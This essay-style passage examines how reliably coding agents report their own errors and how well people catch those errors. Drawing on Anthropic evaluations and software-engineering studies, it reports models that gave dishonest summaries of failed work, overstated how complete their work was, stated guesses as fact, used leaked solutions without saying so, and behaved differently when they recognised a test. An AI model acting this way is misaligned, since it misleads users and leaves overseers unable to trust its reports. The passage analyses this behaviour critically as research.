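Anthropic also tested whether its models check their assumptions and tell the user about problems. It treats poor diligence as a possible *alignment* failure, meaning a failure to act as the developer intends. It reasons that as a model gets better at spotting errors, an error it doesn't mention is more likely to be one it chose to ignore.

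The first test gives the model a small program and asks it to analyse a dataset. Either the data contain a planted flaw or the program handles them badly. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous release, both noticed the problem every time, but Mythos 5 was less direct about it. In one example, an existing script treated missing ages as zero, which lowered the average. Opus 4.8 corrected the average, explained that this went slightly beyond the request and told the user how to undo it. Mythos 5 kept the zeros, called them a "convention" and mentioned that they lowered the results. A careful reader would have learned of the flaw from either answer, but someone who skimmed Mythos 5's answer might have used the wrong average.

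In the second test, the model receives a record of coding work with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or a requested feature that is missing. The user then asks for a summary, sometimes adding that the work looks great. Anthropic made the test hard on purpose by choosing records in which an earlier model had misled the user. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, gives the rates from Anthropic's chart as 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for the new model. Opus 4.8 did slightly better than the new model.

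This is the largest improvement in any of the tests, but it is only in avoiding overstatement. The evidence of failure is already in the conversation, and the model only has to report it. A model could score perfectly and still describe the refund patch as finished, since all the refund tests had passed. The test may also be easier than real use because the model did not do the work it summarizes. The bias Khullar and colleagues found appeared only when a model rated its own patch.

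In the third test, Anthropic asks the model questions about a codebase. The questions look simple, but answering them requires following function calls through several files. A careless model guesses from a variable's name instead. Mythos 5 answered all but one question correctly, about the same as Opus 4.8. This test comes closest to measuring the false beliefs that Wang and colleagues traced in failed patches. But because each question identifies the fact to look up, the test doesn't measure whether a model notices on its own that it is relying on an assumption, as an agent at work must.

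The last test uses a command-line tool that was not in the model's training. In one version, the model has no way to look up the right command, so the correct response is "I don't know." Mythos 5 responded this way every time. In the other version, the user passes on a slightly wrong example from a teammate, and the model can check it. Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first, while Mythos 5 was more likely to run the faulty command and correct itself afterwards. Running the command first works if the mistake produces an error message, but not if the command runs and does the wrong thing.

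Anthropic calls all four evaluations "toy" evaluations. They are short, whereas these failures are most likely in long sessions. Claude passed most of the evaluations almost perfectly, yet the same model reported that a release was healthy after searching for only one error name.

### The trend across models

Two more of Anthropic's tests show that the newest model was not always the most careful. In one, the model needs a tool it doesn't have, such as a program for running code. In the other, the user refers to something that isn't there, such as an attachment. Each test has 500 prompts, and the score is the share of answers in which the model made nothing up. The table lists the models from oldest to newest.

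| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | 85% | 89% | 95% | 87% |
| Missing file or message | 94% | 92% | 91% | 82% |

Anthropic links the lower scores to Mythos 5's general tendency to attempt an answer where Opus 4.8 would decline. On factual questions, this tendency helped overall, because Mythos 5 knew more and gave more right answers. In software work, the same tendency could make an agent more likely to fill a gap in the request without asking, as the refund agent did.

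Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported further progress in reducing outright false claims. During training, a separate model flagged episodes in which the final report contradicted what the model being trained had done. On a shared set of tasks, the two oldest models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, were flagged in 0.59% and 0.46% of episodes. Later models ranged from 0.16% to 0.30%, and Mythos 5.1 was at 0.18%. The rate for Mythos 5.1 was less than half that of either of the oldest models, but most of the fall came before the latest release.

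These rates are low partly because the search counted only clear-cut contradictions. It would probably have caught a false claim of "verified end-to-end" but missed a guess that turned out to be wrong. In a separate set of about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than earlier models to claim it had completed unfinished tasks. Claude Mythos 5 judged those investigations, so the scores leave out any misreports it overlooked.

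After using Mythos 5.1 internally, Anthropic wrote that the model often states guesses it could easily check as facts, exaggerates how complete its work is and fails to verify important claims. Guesses stated as fact had also been the most common problem in the 886 sessions. Anthropic described the model's weaknesses as more modest than those of some earlier models, but gave no counts to compare with the June survey.

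Newer models don't consistently leave less out of their reports, either. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks whose solution was already somewhere in the project, for example in a newer copy of the same software, and checked whether models that used the solution told the user where it came from. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without saying so 70.1% of the time. That was a lower rate than for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and not significantly different from the rates for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. The code may still be good, but the user would think the agent had worked out the fix itself, and might trust it too much on the next task.

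Newer models seem to make fewer false claims that their own logs contradict, but they still often omit things and make claims they haven't checked. The reason may be that training mostly penalizes what a grader can detect, and a false claim about a failed test is much easier to detect than a missing caveat. None of these tests isolates the cause, though. A model can also become more honest about known failures without becoming better at judging its own limits. Barkan and colleagues found that more capable models predicted their limits better only in the Claude family.

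Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Investigators with access to the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, found that in 43% of simulated investigations the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines these figures and objects that Anthropic offers little estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models are more honest when they suspect a test, part of the measured progress will not carry over to ordinary work.

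The training figures have a similar weakness. Anthropic reports that at the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, the model mentioned being graded in most of its long coding episodes. Records of everyday use, such as the 886 sessions, avoid much of this problem. Repeating that survey with each new model, using the same screening prompts, would show the trend better than any of the artificial tests.

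Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that testers found the two models communicated more clearly than earlier versions. Clearer reports are easier to check, but they can be just as wrong. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, still includes advice on what to do when the model ends its turn before finishing the work.

### Longer tasks and less certain feedback

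Agents are also taking on harder work, which gives them more chances to make errors. METR tracks how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need.

Suppose this limit rises from one hour to 24 hours between an older model and a newer one, and the chance of failure is the same in every hour of work. The newer model would then complete a one-hour task about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the older one. A team that kept giving its agent one-hour tasks would see far fewer failures. A team that moved up to 24-hour tasks would still see the agent fail half of them, and each failure would be harder to find because there would be much more work to check.

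Progress is also fastest where success is easy to measure. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR's earlier assessment of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in the September card, explains the difference. That model was strongest when it had a clear measure of success and plenty of objective feedback, but remained below expert level on an open-ended research report and on judging conceptual arguments. METR suspects that feedback is rarer and more expensive in much real research.

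Anthropic found a possible sign of the same weakness when it placed models in a historical snapshot of its systems and asked them to find the cause of problems that its engineers had since solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5. One explanation Anthropic considers is that Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations. An agent that stops at the first plausible cause is more likely to report the wrong one. If agents also settle for their first reading of a request, they are less likely to notice when they have misread it.

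### Fewer errors per step, more errors per project

A model can therefore improve at every step while its finished projects contain more hidden errors. If a project has n steps, the agent makes an error with probability e at each step, and its checks miss a share m of those errors, the expected number of undetected errors is

n × e × m

Suppose an older agent works on projects of 100 steps and makes an error in 2% of steps. A newer agent makes an error in only 0.5% of steps, so the team gives it projects of 1,000 steps. In both cases, the checks miss one error in ten.

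| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a project | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors per 100 steps | 2 | 0.5 |
| Errors made in a project | 2 | 5 |
| Undetected errors in a project | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The newer agent is four times as reliable per step, but its projects contain 2.5 times as many undetected errors. If errors are independent, the chance that a project has at least one such error rises from 18% to 39%.

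The result could be worse if the newer agent mainly avoids errors that the checks would have caught, such as crashes and misspelled names, because the remaining errors would be harder to detect. If the checks missed one in five of them, the average project would have one undetected error. The result could also be better, because a stronger agent may write better checks. If those missed only one error in 25, the longer projects would be no worse than the old ones.

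The comparison is per project, and a 1,000-step project produces more software than a 100-step one. Ten of the older agent's projects would contain two undetected errors in total, so the newer agent does the same amount of work with a quarter as many. That is a real gain for a team that wants to produce a fixed amount of software. It helps less if the team uses the speed to produce ten times as much, or if one undetected error is enough to make a whole project fail.

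The team can also keep projects short. If it gave the newer agent the old 100-step projects, the average would fall from 0.2 undetected errors per project to 0.05.

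## How well people find the errors

As agents take on longer projects, more errors get past their checks, and the people who receive the work have to find them. People often know things that would expose these errors, but in experiments they frequently fail to use that knowledge. On many projects, nobody looks for the errors.

### What a person can bring

The billing manager can catch the refund error without knowing how to program. The manager knows how the company counts days, and can cancel a test subscription on day 10 and see that the screen shows $20 instead of $21. A programmer from another team who reviews the same patch has only the code and the request, and may interpret "unused" the same way the agent did.

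Using software exposes different faults from reading it. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that coding agents find in projects with the bugs that maintainers had fixed there. Bugs that appear only in a specific environment made up 10.8% of those the maintainers fixed but only 0.7% of those the agents found. Maintainers also fixed more mismatches between described and actual behaviour, and more failures that show when someone runs the program. The agents found more logic errors that make a program subtly wrong, and a panel of other agents judged most of their extra findings to be real bugs. Part of the difference arises because users report the bugs they run into to maintainers. The comparison shows no obvious advantage for people in finding subtle logic errors.

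People also comment on a wider range of things than AI reviewers do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examines 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out a defect or suggested an improvement to the code. Human reviewers also asked for explanations, discussed testing and shared knowledge. Asking "why does this subtract from 30?" doesn't point out a defect, but it could reveal the misreading.

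Such a question may have no good answer when an agent wrote the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of code review from articles and Reddit threads by people who work in software. Many of these writers complain that they have to reconstruct the intent behind an agent's code, because no human author ever had one. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they are consistent with the case of the refund patch.

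### Detection rates before coding agents

The highest published figures come from formal inspection, in which a team reads code by a set procedure. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that inspection in one early study found 82% of all defects ever found in a released product. That total excludes defects nobody found, so the true rate was probably lower. In a later study, the reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found, and changing the procedure made almost no difference.

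Most teams now review more informally, and single defects can be hard to spot. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 developers code that failed to handle its input safely, a well-known flaw that is easy to fix. Of these developers, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers then told those who had missed the flaw that it was there, but 60 participants (41%) still never found it. More people found the flaw when the code made a possible attack visible.

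*An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) summarizes a study of the operating system Chromium OS that compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect in longer reviews and less likely to when the change was spread over many directories. The researchers chose which reviews to include, so the counts don't show how often reviewers catch defects.

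Human review was unreliable well before coding agents arrived, and experts disagree even about correct work. When METR had maintainers review human-written patches that their projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%.

### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch subtle errors in an agent's work. The 36 participants each used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks, and in two it contained a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants could read the full requirements at any time, and the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

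They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the supplied checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages.

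Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but much of it was generic, such as rerunning the example from the task description or asking the agent to "check" its code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily show this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

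Once participants saw such a result, they recognized the defect in 30 of 35 cases. Their main difficulty was thinking of the right thing to test, as it was for the models in VIBEPASS.

Participants' confidence was no better than an agent's as a guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they left the defect in place. Time was a better guide, as they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

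Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The 39% is specific to these defects, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Professionals who are accountable for their own product might do considerably better, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes. But the programs were short and the requirements were in writing, whereas a reviewer of the refund patch would have neither the rule nor any sign that it was missing.

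### Automation bias

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. People make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a reviewer approves the refund because every test passed. They make errors of commission when they follow the system's wrong advice, as when a reviewer changes a correct $21 in the help pages to $20 because the agent recommends it.

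The safety report describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if correcting them took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. Code review has the same imbalance, because a reviewer can approve a patch with one click but has to work out what is wrong and explain it in order to object.

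In the best-known early experiment on programmers, run at Stanford, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an AI assistant (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2022). Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

Later results are less stark. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment in which people writing C code with an assistant introduced only about 10% more security bugs. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed tasks both with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but gave limited help in making it secure. The researchers had said they would assess security, yet only a few participants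 explicitly considered it while using Copilot, and many didn't realize their finished code was insecure. Later work therefore seems to support the Stanford finding of misplaced trust more than its finding of a large gap in security. All three experiments tested assistants that help a person write code, so they show less about how people review an agent's finished patch.

Some people, however, prefer a patch they believe a person wrote. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. After each choice, the researchers told them that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, although AI models had written both. Most participants ignored this information, but some switched to the patch they believed was human,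 and a few admitted the bias.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the code labelled as AI-generated for longer, by up to 60% when it was more complex. But their eyes moved across it in steps of about the same length as for the other code, which the researchers take to mean that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers didn't measure whether the extra time helped participants find more faults.

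Suspicion of AI is therefore a weak safeguard. The participants in Iannone's study who switched patches did so because of a false label, not because they had found a fault in the patch they had judged better. Dissanayake's participants had a clear warning that the checks were incomplete, and most still missed the defects. They needed a specific doubt about the code, which general distrust doesn't provide.

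### How much agent work people review

These experiments ask people to judge the code, but in practice a lot of agents' work gets no such review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) sampled 230 merged pull requests by agents from May and June 2026 and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer other than the author. Review rates varied widely between agents, with people reviewing 87.5% of Cursor's pull requests but only 33.3% of Claude Code's. The sample is small and covers only public projects.

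Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests by agents in public projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and AI reviewers handled most of the rest alone. A person took part in reviewing only 16% of all the pull requests.

In projects where both agents and people had submitted pull requests, a human reviewer took part in 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's. These similar rates don't support reading the figure above as a sign that people neglect agents' work in particular. The reviewers' comments did differ. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. The remaining comments include remarks like "thanks" as well as real criticism,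 so a recorded human review may involve little scrutiny.

Other counts are much more reassuring. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked at 11,048 closed pull requests by agents in projects with at least 500 stars, and only 1,249 had no human comment. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of merged pull requests by agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for pull requests by people.

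| | Pull requests by agents | No human reviewer or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifying | 230 merged, mid-2026 | 44% |
| Duma and colleagues | 33,596 in projects with 100+ stars | 84% |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 11,048 closed, in projects with 500+ stars | 11% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, mid-2025 | Over 50% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, early 2026 | About 14% |

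The estimates differ because the researchers chose different projects and counted different things. One important choice is whether to count a review by the developer who started the agent as independent. In Agarwal's data, that developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests. People appear to review agents' work more than human work if these reviews are counted, and less if they are not. Developers may also read the code before they submit it, which none of these records include.

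*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests at a software firm whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the firm had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

The company coped mostly by having AI review the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from 39% to 21%, and about half still got an approval without a comment.

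The feared collapse in quality didn't appear. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature, a rough sign that there was no rush of repairs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found no link between agents' pull requests and a higher risk of bugs in public projects.

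These results are the strongest evidence for reducing human review. But both studies count an error only after someone has noticed it and changed the code. Either study would have counted the refund patch as a success as long as no customer complained about the dollar. He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

### What repeated approval does to reviewers

Reviewers also become more likely to approve agents' work as they see more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents in 2025. These reviewers approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in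 general.

Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this best, because a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reasons would keep inspecting as closely. But if the agents' code improved during 2025, careful reviewers would also find less to comment on and approve more of it, and the researchers did not measure the code's quality. They did find that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, and *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that the effect remains after allowing for the size of the change. However, each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so it is hard to separate the effects of experience and date.

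This trend could be consistent with the growing review coverage that Agarwal and colleagues found. More pull requests could be getting a human review while each review becomes lighter, as happened with comments at He's company.

In Dissanayake's experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that alertness fades quickly during a run of good work by an agent, which makes the agent's next error harder to catch.

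People who let agents write their code may also lose the skill to find faults in it over time. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When they later extended the program without the agent, most of the advantage disappeared. This shows that people had learned less about one program, which is a problem for a reviewer, but it doesn't show that their general ability had declined.

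Many surveyed developers recognize the problem. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, of whom 93.1% said AI had solved a problem for them that they then didn't understand, and 28.4% felt that their skills were eroding. Only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and all but one had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey that Coleman Parkes ran for Undo. That survey concluded that agents have moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo sells tools for diagnosing software failures, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

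However, developers' impressions of their own work can be badly wrong. In METR's 2025 study, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI and misjudged how it affected their speed. He and colleagues compare this result with their own. At He's company, developers submitted about 44% more pull requests in newer projects after they adopted AI, but only 12% more in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. The slowdown in METR's study also came from mature projects, so it may not apply to new ones or to newer agents. Self-reports about skill and careful reading deserve the same caution as those about speed.

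### Reading less, but choosing what to read

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end for two reasons. Reviewers can't keep up, so review becomes a formality, and people are poorly placed to spot an agent's errors by reading its changes on a screen. The figures from He's company support the first reason, and Dissanayake's results lend some support to the second. The essay also claims that agents can take over every purpose of review. That doesn't follow for errors like the refund error, which an agent can't detect without being told the rule.

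If people can't read every change carefully, a team has to choose which ones to review. Suppose it merges 1,000 changes a month, 50 of them contain a subtle error, and a reviewer catches 40% of the errors in the changes they read. Reading everything would catch 20 errors. Reading a random tenth would catch 2. Reading the riskiest tenth would catch 10, if that tenth contained half of the errors. The team would catch half as many errors as it would by reading everything, with a tenth of the reading, and reviewers would have time to be more careful.

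The gain depends entirely on knowing which changes are risky, and agents' confidence ratings are too unreliable to show this. Many of the practitioners in Agarwal's study would instead sort changes by possible harm, requiring a person to approve changes to payments or logins and leaving routine changes to automatic checks. The errors found this way are more serious, though no more numerous.

A small random sample is still useful for estimating how common errors are. If reviewers find 2 errors in 100 randomly chosen changes and usually catch 40% of errors, the true number is probably nearer 5. A team could estimate its reviewers' detection rate by occasionally planting a known error and removing it before release, though planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones. Telling reviewers the results might also keep them alert. Dissanayake's participants fixed 28% of silent defects in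 the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. They had also had more practice by then, so the feedback may explain only part of the improvement.

### Checking the specification instead of the code

Checking the specification instead of the code, as Kleppmann and others expect people to do, is harder than it sounds. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged whether AI-written assertions correctly described what a function does. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than guessing. They were about equally confident in both cases.

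One assertion in the paper is about a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The assertion should skip only the comparison of each number with itself, but it skips every pair with equal values, so it ignores two identical numbers even though the distance between them is zero. The mistake is one condition in one line, like the difference between "<" and "≤" in the refund proof.

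If 80 of 100 assertions were correct, programmers judging at these rates would approve about 59 correct ones and 10 incorrect ones. Their review would reduce the share of wrong assertions from 20% to about 15%, but it would also reject about 21 correct ones. Plain-language explanations from a model didn't improve the programmers' judgement overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than good ones, and made the programmers more confident than having no explanation did.

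It may be better to show people worked examples. Dissanayake's participants recognized the defect in most cases once they saw a wrong result, though the studies differ too much to compare directly. A refund agent could easily list what a customer would get back on days 1, 10 and 30, and the billing manager could check those three amounts without reading any formula.

The manager would do better still to write down the correct amounts before seeing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely less on an AI's wrong answers when they have to decide before they see its recommendation. A manager who has already written $30, $21 and $1 will notice that the agent has $29, $20 and $0, but one who sees only the agent's list may find it plausible, especially since a $0 refund on the last day sounds reasonable. These studies didn't test this on coding agents, but it takes a few minutes and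 uses the knowledge that the agent lacks.

### Trying the product

A person can also look for errors by using the software without reading the code. This is the natural way to find the faults that *PROBE* associates with maintainers, such as visible failures and behaviour that doesn't match the description. For example, completing a purchase would reveal that DAPLab's promotional code displays "Discount applied!" but charges the full price. Users in Anthropic's sessions also caught some of the agent's mistakes when the software visibly failed.

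No one seems to have measured what share of errors this method finds. A few minutes of use won't reveal a security hole, a failure that needs thousands of simultaneous users, or an error on an input that nobody tries. The person testing also has to think about what to try. In DAPLab's shop, for instance, a cart with only the coat in it wouldn't show that the discount rule was faulty.

Its main advantage is that people who know the rules can take part even if they can't read code. But if the screen shows only "Your refund is on its way", the billing manager will also miss the error, and a customer checking their bank statement will be the first person able to notice the missing dollar.
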